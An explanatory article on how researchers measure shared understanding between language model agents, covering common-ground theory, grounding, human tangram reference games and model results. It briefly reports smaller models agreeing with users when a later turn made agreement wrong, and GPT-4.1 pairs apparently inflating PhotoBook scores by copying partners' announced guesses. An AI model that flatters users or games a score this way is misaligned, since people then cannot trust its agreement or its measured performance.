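# Measuring whether language model agents build shared understanding when they coordinate

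## What shared understanding is and what would show it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, acts over several steps, sending messages or using tools. Companies and researchers now use these agents in pairs and teams, and the agents coordinate mostly by writing to one another. Suppose one agent manages a shop's customer records and writes to another, "Please remove the old addresses before Friday's catalogue mailing." The request covers only addresses that customers have since replaced. The second agent replies "Got it" and deletes every address entered before this year, so people who have lived in the same house for ten years get no catalogue.

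A reply of "Got it" shows that the message arrived and that the receiver has no question about it. It doesn't show understanding, which would mean that the second agent took "old" the way the first one meant it. *Conversational Grounding*, a project page from the laboratory Articulab, which studies human and machine conversation, calls this gap an "illusion of grounding", in which a model produces the phrases of someone who has understood but the state it acts from stays the same. The laboratory wrote pairs of replies to dialogues in which a speaker had corrected or cancelled something. One reply respected the change and the other ignored it, and the researchers checked which one a model rated as more probable. GPT-4, now an old model, did well, but smaller models often just agreed with the user, even where a later turn had made agreement wrong.

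In studies of this kind, "understanding" refers to a functional property. An agent has it when its state and behaviour depend in the right way on what its partner meant. Researchers can measure this property without taking a view on whether language models experience anything, and the studies do not settle that question.

### Common ground and the regress

Psychologists and philosophers use the term common ground for what partners know or believe together and take each other to know. Matching beliefs are not enough. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the subject, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there, and each must also believe that they both expect this and that the expectation is shared. Two strangers who visit the museum at noon every day out of habit would also meet there, but they would have no common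 ground about it.

Requiring that people also know their understanding is shared leads to a regress. The philosopher David Lewis described the idea in 1969 as common knowledge, and Stephen Schiffer followed in 1972 with what he called mutual knowledge. On Schiffer's definition, A and B mutually know that p when A knows that p, B knows that p, A knows that B knows that p, B knows that A knows that p, A knows that B knows that A knows that p, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* uses "mutual knowledge" in a weaker sense, to mean only that each person knows p, as when every student in a class separately knows that the instructor will be late.

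In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall use a story to explain why the list can't stop after two or three lines. Ann and Bob read in the early newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later finds the paper, recognises his circle, and realises that Bob has no idea she has seen it. Both now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks him whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will assume she still believes the early edition and think of the wrong film. Letting Bob know that Ann has seen the correction fixes this case. But Clark and Marshall then build another, in which Ann secretly watches Bob discover her own pencil mark on the listing. The same misreading returns one level up, and they can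 keep building such cases at higher levels without end.

People nonetheless choose such phrases in a few seconds. They might be checking only the first few levels, but Clark and Marshall doubt it. They suggest that reasoning beyond the fourth level is easily disrupted. Children of six to eight often refer to things successfully, yet in one study at least half of the twelve-year-olds could not describe one person thinking about what another was thinking about the first. The propositions to check also multiply quickly as people are added. For four levels, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten.

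Clark and Marshall's own answer adapts an idea of Lewis's. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and each seeing the other look. Ann does not need the list. She needs some state of affairs, G, such that:

- she and Bob both have reason to believe that G holds;
- G indicates to each of them that the other has reason to believe it too;
- G indicates to both of them that p, in this case that there is a candle on the table.

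Either of them could work out any line of the regress from G when needed, so neither has to check or store the lines in advance. Shared evidence stops the regress with the help of the assumptions that Bob is paying attention at the same moment as Ann and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she draws. The weaker the evidence, the more the partners have to assume. Seeing a thing together is the strongest basis. Mentioning it in conversation is weaker, because the speaker must also assume that the listener understood the words. Even strangers can presuppose what everyone in their community knows, provided that both know they both belong to it.

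Philosophers still disagree about this. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, defend Lewis's version of common knowledge against a case in which a fact seems plainly public to the people present but cannot be common knowledge in the endless, iterated sense. A 2026 talk at UQAM in Montreal, *Conversation without common ground*, was about how to model conversation without the notion of common ground at all. For measurement, the useful part is the idea of a shared basis, because a researcher can look for one or take it away.

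The context window is where to look for the basis of shared understanding between language model agents. It is the text a model can read when it produces its next output, and it holds the agent's standing instructions, the messages so far, tool results, and any private notes the surrounding software keeps for it. The window has a maximum length, so the software may cut or summarise older text. Beyond the window, an agent has only what it learned in training and any files it can reopen. Each agent has its own window, and a message that appears in both is the closest equivalent to the candle, while a private note appears in only one. If the software drops the message from one window, the other agent may get no sign that this shared basis is gone. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) deliberately reset one agent's context after every round in some runs of a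 bargaining game, so that only its partner still has a record of their earlier dealings.

The shared basis for a name can be private or public. A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to see and name something. *Predictors of Miscommunication*, which takes the idea from Brennan and Clark (1996), adds that partners often reach a pact after several failed attempts. A convention is a way of naming that holds across a community. Lewis's definition also covers two friends who always meet at the same booth in Grand Central Station, but it is clearer to keep the word for community-wide use. Suppose two agents settle on calling a half-filled customer record "a limper". If the name depends on a pact, a third agent that never saw their exchange should not understand it. If the third agent does understand it, the name was a convention or easy to guess, and the first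 two did not need a pact to use it. Most of what researchers know about how pacts form comes from experiments in which pairs of people describe ambiguous tangram figures to each other.

### Presentation, acceptance and repair

Grounding is the process by which partners establish that they have understood something well enough for their purpose. Many theories of discourse had left it out, and let a speaker add to common ground simply by uttering the right sentence. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, objected that a listener may be distracted, mishear a word or think of the wrong person, and that the two sets of beliefs then drift apart unnoticed. They divided each contribution to a conversation into two phases:

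- Presentation: A puts forward an utterance, on the assumption that if B gives evidence of a certain strength, A can believe that B has understood it.
- Acceptance: B gives evidence of believing that B has understood, on the assumption that A, on registering the evidence, will believe so too.

A contribution to a conversation succeeds when the speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the grounding criterion and illustrate it with a recorded British conversation. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On their account, the man had succeeded in asking his question only once she began an answer that he let stand, not when he finished his sentence.

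They also distinguish four states that a listener can be in for any stretch of speech: not noticing it, noticing it without hearing it properly, hearing it correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. The agent that deleted the addresses had the equivalent of perfect hearing, because every word of the request was in its context window. By replying "Got it", it implied that it had also understood what the request meant, but it had not.

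Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a partner can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column applies them to the shop's records.

| Kind of evidence | What the partner does | What the second agent might have sent |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on attending, with no sign of trouble | Nothing: a text channel has no gaze or posture |
| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever ought to come next | "Should I keep a backup?" |
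| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | "Got it." |
| Demonstration | Shows what it has taken the speaker to mean | "I'll delete everything entered before January." |
| Display | Repeats the speaker's words | "Remove the old addresses before Friday's mailing." |

The demonstration would have exposed the mistake at once. The verbatim display, supposedly the strongest evidence, would have left it hidden, because both agents accepted the word "old" but differed over what it covered. The computer scientist David Traum objects to this ranking more generally in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, noting that a paraphrase shows some understanding while a repetition shows only perception. Repetition does suit exact content such as a telephone number, though, and in the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back more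 than 70% of the time.

If B's acceptance is itself an utterance, it would seem to need accepting in turn. Clark and Schaefer solve this by proposing that partners expect weaker evidence at each step. In one of their recordings, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second moves on with "thanks very much", which nobody needs to acknowledge.

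Repair is the noticing and correcting of a misunderstanding. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, a speaker asks his partner who evaluates a property, and she names the building society's surveyor. He replies that he meant who decides the asking price. Her answer gave him evidence of how she had understood "evaluates", so he could correct the misunderstanding. A bare "Got it" doesn't show how the message was understood, so the sender has no such chance to correct it. In the address exchange, the first opportunity for repair comes after the deletion, when somebody looks at the file.

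According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, partners try to minimise their joint effort, the work that both do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. This principle of least collaborative effort would explain why people usually correct their own slips before anyone else can, since a correction by the listener takes extra turns. It also explains why a speaker will offer a rough description and let the listener help to finish it. However, Davies (2006) coded the effort that speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues and found more support for a principle of least individual effort, in which people try to reduce their own work rather than the joint work.

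Both principles need care when the speakers are language models. A model can write another three hundred words with a little more computing time and no fatigue. Its messages also resemble email in Clark and Brennan's comparison of media, because the receiver can reread them and the sender can revise them before sending. Long messages, or a lack of acknowledgments like "uh huh", may therefore reflect what the medium makes easy, so a researcher cannot assume they show a failure to understand.

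### Grounding acts, and a rival account

Traum's larger complaint was that nobody can apply the two phases in the middle of a conversation, because whether a presentation is complete depends on what is said next. After someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning", the presentation is complete if the partner replies "ok", but only half finished if the speaker first adds "and load it with oranges".

In his thesis, *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (1994), Traum had developed an alternative that labels each utterance with one or more grounding acts. A speaker can initiate a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask the partner for a repair or an acknowledgement, or cancel it. Each act moves the unit from one state to another. Initiating a unit leaves it waiting for an acknowledgement, and the partner's "ok" marks it as grounded. After a request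 for repair, the unit needs both a correction and a new acknowledgement. The grounded state is only a current best guess, and a later repair can reopen the unit.

A coder or a program can apply these labels turn by turn, which has made them attractive for studying transcripts. But the scheme treats all acknowledgements alike, so it would count the address exchange as grounded because one agent initiated and the other acknowledged. Traum himself called the split between grounded and ungrounded an oversimplification. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026) presents a scale of degrees, on which repeating the content back and merely signalling agreement are separate grades.

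Traum also proposes a more searching check, which is whether a reply would still make sense if the earlier message had never been sent. A short answer makes little sense without its question, so it is strong evidence that the question got through. "OK" is weaker evidence because it fits after almost any message. Traum cites a proof by Halpern and Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over an unreliable channel. It would be unreasonable to hold agents to a stricter standard than the grounding criterion, which requires only enough mutual understanding for the purpose at hand.

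The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that people in dialogue seldom need to keep track of what their partner knows, and seldom do so. In their account, hearing a word or a sentence structure automatically makes it easier for the listener to reuse, an effect called priming. Alignment in words encourages alignment in grammar and meaning, until the partners have similar mental models of the situation they are discussing. They reason about each other's knowledge mainly when this automatic process fails.

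Both accounts predict that partners will end up using the same words, so shared vocabulary cannot distinguish between them. Changing partners can help, because priming should carry a word over to the next partner, whereas a speaker who treats the word as a pact should explain it again to a newcomer. The ambiguity is worse with language models than with people. A model readily repeats expressions already in its context, so two agents both writing "old addresses" ten times is very little evidence that they understand the phrase in the same way.

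### What a test can find

People use "shared understanding" for at least three different findings. The weakest is sameness of content, where a researcher asks each agent separately which addresses to delete and both give the same list. Mutual belief also requires each agent to believe that the other has that list in mind and believes the same of it. The third finding is control over action, where the second agent runs the deletion an hour later and deletes the agreed addresses because the two had agreed on them.

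Two people can believe the same thing without mutual belief. Ann and Bob both knew the right film and would still have misunderstood each other. An agent may also agree to a plan and state it correctly when asked, but fall back on some default when it acts. Yao and colleagues measure this as stated-vs-actual coherence, which is whether an agent's purchases follow the plan it agreed on with its partner. A test that ends with the conversation would miss such a lapse.

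Mutual belief is the hardest of the three to observe, because asking an agent what its partner believes may prompt reasoning that the agent would not have done on its own. What an agent leaves unsaid can be better evidence. If the first agent writes "same again for the May list" without explanation, it is relying on the second to know what "old" meant earlier. If the second agent then removes the right addresses, that reliance was justified.

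### What else could explain success

Suppose that the mailing goes out correctly. The agents may have understood each other, but a test has to exclude several duller explanations first.

Shared training is most obvious when the agents are a same-model pair, two copies of one model. Both copies may be disposed to read "old" in the same way even without any conversation. This overlap would count as communal common ground, like the knowledge that two doctors can presuppose in each other, only if it met Clark and Marshall's condition that both partners know they both belong to the community. An agent may not know what model its partner is. Even if it does, the overlap existed before the first message, so it is no evidence that the messages built anything. Shared training is a weaker explanation for agreement in a mixed pair, made of two different models or of a human and a model, but it remains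 possible because different models learn from much of the same public text.

The first agent could instead have sent the record number of every address to delete. Such exhaustive description works, and in a real office it may be sensible. It shows that the second agent can follow a list, but not whether the two agents could have coordinated using only the phrase "the old ones".

Success is also weak evidence of shared understanding if one agent could have solved the task alone. For example, a second agent with access to the change log could see which addresses customers had replaced, whatever the request said. To rule this out, researchers divide the necessary facts between the agents and check that neither can finish the task without the other's facts.

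Researchers can also prompt agents to show the very behaviour the study is meant to detect. If they instruct each agent to repeat requests back, or to shorten its names for things over time, the transcripts will look like a clear case of grounding. This shows how well the models follow prompts, unless the behaviour also appears in runs without the instruction.

Agents can also succeed by luck. If customers had since replaced every address entered before this year, the second agent's misreading would still have produced a flawless mailing list. Lucky matches are more common when there are fewer options: two agents choosing at random between two names will match half the time. Repeated rounds help separate luck from shared understanding, as does a run in which the agents cannot communicate. Yao and colleagues include this no-talk baseline to measure how well agents do with only guesses and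 default choices. They also had each model solve every problem alone with all the facts, to check that pairs weren't failing just because the calculations were too hard.

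## Human reference games and the measures taken from them

In a reference game, one partner, the director, describes items so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. Psychologists have used such games since the 1960s because they can control what each partner sees, who may speak and how often an item is repeated. They usually choose items with no established name. Tangrams, figures made from seven simple shapes, are a common choice because two people shown the same figure will often describe it differently.

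### Why descriptions get shorter

In 1964 the psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported that people use fewer and fewer words when they refer to the same figure repeatedly. For example, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" might become "martini". The shortening depended at least partly on whether the listener could talk back. In a 1966 experiment by the same psychologists, people speaking into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people with a live listener. Practice at describing the figures can therefore explain at most part of the shortening.

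Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs let both players talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with a screen between them, each student with an identical set of 12 tangram cards. The director's cards lay in a fixed order, and the matcher had to arrange hers in the same order. Each pair did six trials, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers misplaced only 2% of the cards.

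One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth trial called it "the ice skater". Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later quoted a pair from the same experiment who at first needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure that seemed to be climbing stairs, but eventually needed only four words and two turns.

The elimination of cards during a trial can't explain the drop in words from one trial to the next, because every new trial started with all 12 cards again. Within each trial, directors did use fewer words towards the end, when fewer cards remained and a thinner description would do, with almost none needed for the twelfth card. But this effect faded over the trials. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each further position on the first trial and only 0.4 fewer on the sixth. Some fading is inevitable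 once descriptions are short, but the fall within a trial also shrank in proportion, from about three quarters on the first trial to less than half on the last, based on a straight-line fit.

The experiment also suggests that listeners help speakers refer. In the tangram transcripts, matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first trial and 3% in the last. Occasionally they supplied the name themselves. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", and on the next trial the director used her description. These exchanges are evidence against the idea that referring is the speaker's job alone. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, attribute a version of that idea to Olson, who held that speakers look at the alternatives and choose a description just sufficient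 to single out the target.

However, the partners stayed the same for all six trials, so a director who kept saying "the ice skater" might by then have said it to anyone.

### Names that belong to a pair

Brennan and Clark, whose 1996 paper introduced the conceptual pact, used everyday objects that already had common names. When a loafer appeared among other shoes, "the shoe" didn't identify it, so the director might call it "the loafer". Once the other shoes were gone, "the shoe" was enough, but people often kept using the more specific name. Speakers who chose the simplest adequate name each time would have said "the shoe".

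This is modest evidence for a pact, because people often say more than they need to. Changing the partner is a better test. Speakers who moved to a new partner were more likely to return to the simpler name than speakers who kept the same partner. A private habit or priming would have carried over to the new partner. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark likewise found that a pair's short labels did not transfer to a new matcher.

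In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan tested whether people reuse a name just because they associate it with an object, or because they have agreed on it with a particular partner. Each listener first settled on a name with a speaker who was working for the experimenters. Then either that speaker or a newcomer used a different name for the same object. Listeners were slower to find the object when their original partner used the new name than when a newcomer did. If listeners had only associated the name with the object, it would not have mattered who was speaking.

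The effects of changing partners rule out any explanation in which the partner's identity makes no difference. But none of these findings proves that people reason about what their partner believes. Ordinary memory could produce much the same pattern if meeting a familiar partner brings back the words used with that person.

Schober and Clark (1989) kept the partners together and added overhearers, who listened to a director and matcher and tried to place the same figures but could not speak. Even overhearers who heard the whole game did worse than the matcher, so the words alone did not carry everything needed. Those who started listening in the third round did worse still, since by then the pair was already using its short names.

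The usual explanation is that overhearers did worse mostly because they couldn't stop the director and ask questions, as the matcher could, and had to rely on descriptions that someone else had found clear enough. If so, the pair need not have had anything like a private code. Later experiments with outsiders fit this explanation. Outsiders identify more figures when they get a pair's descriptions in the original order than in reverse, and when all the descriptions come from one game instead of a mixture of ten.

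In all these experiments the outsiders still scored far above chance. Even when partners try to hide their meaning, overhearers can often work out what they are referring to. A name like "the ice skater" is partly a pact between the partners and partly a decent description. Expecting an outsider to fail completely is therefore too strict, and the useful measure is how much worse the outsider does than the partner.

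### Different pairs, different names

In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) moved the tangram task online and analysed 83 pairs, about ten times as many as in the 1986 experiment. Partners typed to each other in a chat box. On each trial, the director saw one of 12 tangrams highlighted, the matcher clicked on a guess, and both then learned the result. Each tangram was the target once in each of six blocks, for a total of 72 trials.

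In spoken games, descriptions could get shorter because directors talk until they are interrupted and matchers interrupt sooner as the game goes on. Interruptions were impossible in this typed game, since each message arrived whole, yet directors still planned shorter messages. The share of matchers who sent at least one message also fell, from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last.

Directors shortened their description of a tangram less if the matcher had got that tangram wrong in the previous block. An error had no such effect on the next trial, which involved a different tangram. A general increase in attention or annoyance after a mistake would have affected that trial too, so the directors seem to have been tracking which descriptions had failed.

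Directors also shortened their descriptions selectively. Between the first block and the last, 91% of determiners such as "the" disappeared, compared with 59% of nouns. Grammatically linked words tended to disappear together, so a whole phrase about the arms might go at once. A director's most distinctive word for a tangram, meaning one used for few or no other tangrams at the start, survived to the final block about 24% to 31% of the time. A word picked at random from the first description survived 2.5% to 6.6% of the time.

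Different pairs often settled on different short names for the same tangram, so the pictures alone did not determine the names. Hawkins and colleagues compared the descriptions using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. As the game went on, each director's successive descriptions of a figure became more alike, while those of different pairs became less alike. For one figure, several pairs ended up with "ghost", "flying" or "angel", and many others had names of their own.

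The differences between pairs may not come from anything the partners worked out together. A director may have had "ghost" in mind from the start, added a long description in case the matcher didn't see the resemblance, and dropped the extra words when nothing went wrong. The researchers say their data rule out a strong preference shared by everyone, but not strong preferences that vary from person to person. To distinguish a personal preference from a negotiated name, experimenters have to ask directors for their preferred labels before the game or give them a new partner after it.

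### Accuracy, effort and overlap

Researchers now use a fairly standard set of measures for these games. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) define them in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* for a game in which a director and a matcher put pictures of 12 baskets in order over four rounds. They calculate each measure for each pair in each round, then average across pairs.

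**Accuracy** is the percentage of items the matcher identifies correctly in a round. A matcher who clicks at random on one of 12 tangrams will be right 8.33% of the time, as *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes for the Hawkins data. People do far better from the start. In the first block, matchers who stayed silent were wrong 23% of the time and those who used the chat were wrong 20% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking may still have helped, since matchers may have asked more about the harder figures. But a stranger's first description was usually enough without discussion, so high accuracy is weak evidence that two partners have built up common ground.

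The set-up can also inflate accuracy if matchers can get the last item by elimination. Zeng and colleagues gave matchers four extra baskets that the director never described, to prevent this. Human averages may also leave out the worst players. Hawkins and colleagues excluded eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing, so a comparison with unfiltered model pairs would need to allow for that.

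**Effort** is measured by the number of words and turns in a round. These counts include questions, corrections and false starts, so they reflect the effort of the whole exchange. They are hard to compare across studies. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted all the director's words, including those that gave a card's position, while Hawkins and colleagues removed remarks such as "ok" and "good job" before counting. People also used fewer words when typing than in the earlier spoken games. Even within one study, a large drop in words may only mean that the first descriptions were long. Hawkins and colleagues had planned to test whether more early messages from the matcher led to more shortening later, but realised that those messages also made directors write more at the start, which guaranteed a larger drop.

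**Length of the referring expression** measures only the words that pick out the item. Zeng and colleagues count only content words, leaving out words such as "the" and "with". They used GPT-5 to find the expressions in the dialogues and checked its extractions against human annotations of a similar set of dialogues, where it scored 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement).

**Lexical overlap** is the share of the current expression that the pair already used for the same item in the previous round:

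overlap = content words shared with the previous round's expression ÷ content words in the current expression

The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores word order. If a word occurs twice in the current expression, both occurrences count as shared only if it also occurred twice in the previous one.

Suppose a director in the first round calls a tangram "tall skater leaning left, thin arms stretched forward", which has eight content words. The table gives four possible expressions for the second round. Its last column shows the measure of shortening that Hawkins and colleagues used, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new length to the old. It is zero if the length stays the same and negative if the expression gets shorter.

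| Second-round expression | Content words | Shared | Overlap | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "skater, arms forward" | 3 | 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0 | −0.98 |
| "tall skater leaning left, thin arms stretched forward" | 8 | 8 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.0 | 0 |
| "skater with bent knees, looking left" | 5 | 2 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | −0.47 |
| "ballerina" | 1 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 | −2.08 |

A pair that shortens an eight-word description to three of those words and a pair that repeats all eight both get a perfect overlap of 1.0. Only the first pair has saved effort, by trusting that three words are now enough. Because overlap alone cannot show a conceptual pact, Zeng and colleagues interpret it together with length.

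A low score can mislead too. The pair that switched to "ballerina" may have found a better name that both now understand, yet it scores zero. In the Hawkins games, 43% of the words in the final descriptions had not appeared in the first ones. Some were closely related to the original words, such as "leg" for "foot", and others were names the pair found during the game, such as "portrait", which one pair adopted in the third block.

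Overlap may reveal little about how pairs change over repeated rounds. In the basket game, the accuracy of the 32 human pairs rose by about 4 percentage points from one round to the next, and their dialogue shrank by about 75 words and 4 turns, but their overlap showed no significant trend.

The same person directed every round of this game, so much of the overlap score may come from one person repeating their own wording. A director with a good memory could score highly even with an inattentive matcher. Researchers can see mutual adoption better if the partners swap roles, because they can then check whether each uses the names the other introduced.

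### Overlap by chance

Two people who have never met will share some words when they describe the same thing. If a tangram has a triangle on top, both descriptions are likely to include "triangle", and the instructions may lead everyone to use words like "left" and "person". How much the descriptions overlap depends heavily on the material. For the common objects in one of Brennan and Clark's studies, people in different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term. That chance would be much higher for pictures with an obvious name. Whether an overlap of 0.6 is impressive may therefore depend on the game.

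Researchers need to estimate how much two speakers' language would overlap if they did the same task but never interacted. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) made such an estimate for everyday conversation by combining turns from different conversations into artificial dialogues. After controlling for repeated words, they found that people in real conversations reused each other's grammatical constructions less often than speakers in the artificial dialogues did. This counts against the view that speakers automatically adopt each other's grammar. Duran and colleagues (2019) developed the approach into a general tool that measures alignment in words, grammar and meaning, and compares real partners with re-paired speakers.

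Both methods subtract the overlap between re-paired speakers from the overlap between real partners. If real partners overlap by 0.7 and re-paired speakers by 0.5, shared history can account for at most 0.2. The comparison is only fair if the artificial pairs match the real ones in other respects. Speakers describing different figures would have fewer words in common for that reason alone, and pairing a first-round description with a sixth-round one would compare a long expression with a short one.

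Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, applied this method to 42 human pairs who had played a tangram game with alternating roles. As controls, they made pseudo-pairs by joining turns from two real pairs, so that the speakers shared a task but no history. The joined turns had to describe the same shape at a similar point in each game. Real pairs averaged 16.7 shared wordings and pseudo-pairs 0.7, but the real pairs also played about eight times as many rounds, so the difference per round was roughly three to one. They found that people aligned reliably more with their real partners and that the gap grew over the game, whereas pairs of GPT-5 agents showed no such gap.

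Hawkins and colleagues had used shuffling for a related purpose. They pooled the similarity scores from within pairs and across pairs, randomly reassigned the two labels 1,000 times, and measured the difference between the groups each time. The actual difference was 2.65 standard deviations, while 95% of the shuffled differences lay between −0.09 and 0.09. The resemblance between descriptions within a pair is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But it could come from either the partnership or one director's usual way of talking, which is why the origin of the re-paired turns matters so much.

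## Reference games played by language models

People playing these games shorten their descriptions without being asked. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five models that accept both images and text do the same: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus, and the open models IDEFICS-80B and LLaVA-1.5. All five are now old, but later studies still refer to the results. The experiments were based on recordings of 54 games between people. Each game used four similar photographs, and each photograph came up six times. A model playing the matcher received the messages that the human director had sent. A model playing the director wrote its own messages, and GPT-4 played the matcher.

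The best models coped well with human shorthand. When the four photographs appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude eventually reached 100% accuracy, about the same as human matchers. When GPT-4 saw each message without the history, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on the first repetition to 83.8% on the last, as the human directors' messages grew shorter. The perfect scores came from an easy version of the game in which each photograph kept the same letter throughout. A model could answer "B" without using the picture, because similar words had gone with "B" before. When the researchers reshuffled the photographs before every trial, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, which could be chance.

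None of the models became briefer on their own as directors. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly strong instructions. GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages when asked to give no more information than the matcher needed, though GPT-4 did so only a little. Gemini also shortened its messages when explicitly told to, but all three models kept introducing new words. Hua and Artzi measured this with the word novelty rate, which is the number of words added or swapped since the director's last description of the same picture, relative to the length of the message. Dropped words don't count. The three models behaved like people only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to keep a message once it could get no shorter. Hua and Artzi thought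 such a prompt was too specific to this game to be a general remedy.

### A good score for the wrong reason

In PhotoBook, another game that researchers first ran with people, two players each have a private set of photographs and talk to work out which ones they share. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played 50 games with a copy of itself. In each of three rounds, both players marked three photographs as common or different, so a pair could score up to 18 points.

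| Players | Points (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 pairs | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini pairs | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku pairs | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

The first of the four measures, grounding efficiency, consists of points, words and turns. The second, content alignment, uses an automatic score for how closely a text matches an image. It had no relation to success. People's descriptions matched the images less and less as they dropped details, yet people scored the most points. The third, the word novelty rate, fell for every kind of pair and fastest for people. This result covers only part of the dialogue, because the software found just 55% of the referring expressions in a hand-checked sample. The fourth compares the overall style of the dialogues with that of human ones. GPT-4o-mini came closest, but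 a pair can sound human and still misunderstand each other.

GPT-4.1's respectable score of 15 points appears to come partly from players copying their partners' guesses. In 56 of the 150 rounds, the correct answers were the same for both players, for example "common, different, common", so a player who copied its partner's announced guesses would be right whenever the partner was. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more in these rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. When Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the difference shrank to 0.26. The copying would not be visible in the total score, and a transcript full of agreement might even look like good grounding.

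### Baskets: a falling score

Zeng and colleagues ran their basket game with every combination of human and GPT-5.2 so they could study the director and matcher roles separately. The 89 pairs comprised 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2s, 22 pairs with a human director and a GPT-5.2 matcher, and 17 with a GPT-5.2 director and a human matcher. The same 12 baskets appeared in a new order each round, and the partners could write to each other freely. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies quick. They had started with GPT-4o, but the game was too complex for it.

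Human pairs began at about 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the fourth round, while writing less and less. The GPT-5.2 pairs started at 92.2% but fell to 90.1%, 84.4% and 76.6% in later rounds. They wrote about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as people did, and 1,384 in the last. Their referring expressions used about 37 content words per basket in both rounds. Lexical overlap stayed at about 0.6, a little above the human level, because the directors kept reusing their long descriptions.

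In one sample dialogue, the GPT-5.2 director describes a picnic basket as fully in the fourth round as in the first, down to the side on which the lid opens. The matcher repeats nearly all of it and asks for confirmation. This is partly due to the prompts, which encouraged confirmation, but GPT-5.2 asked for it whether or not there was any doubt. Directors also added new details to descriptions that had already worked, and in later rounds they sometimes described the wrong basket or went through the grid in the wrong order. These mistakes lowered accuracy too, which makes the results harder to interpret, because a pair can lose points when the director loses its place in the grid even if both partners have a good name for every basket.

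Pairs with a GPT-5.2 director and a human matcher did worst over time, starting at 85% and losing about 15 percentage points per round. In one game, the matcher asked four questions in the second round about a basket with a band below its rim, and placed it correctly. In the third round, the director described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. Human matchers rated how much the collaboration improved at 2.1 out of 5 in these pairs, compared with 4.9 when the director was human.

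When a human directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and stayed roughly flat, and the pairs used the most words and turns. The people did most of the adapting. For example, one director picked up GPT-5.2's mention of a rabbit basket's feet and by the end was calling it "the front facing rabbit with feet", but GPT-5.2 replied by mentioning the red eyes again too.

Zeng and colleagues then varied the set-up for pairs of models. The table below shows the percentage of baskets placed correctly. The first row comes from the main experiment, and the others come from the new conditions, which were each run at most twice and so provide little more than anecdotal evidence.

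| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Same, simpler prompt | 100.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Two GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Two GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Two GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
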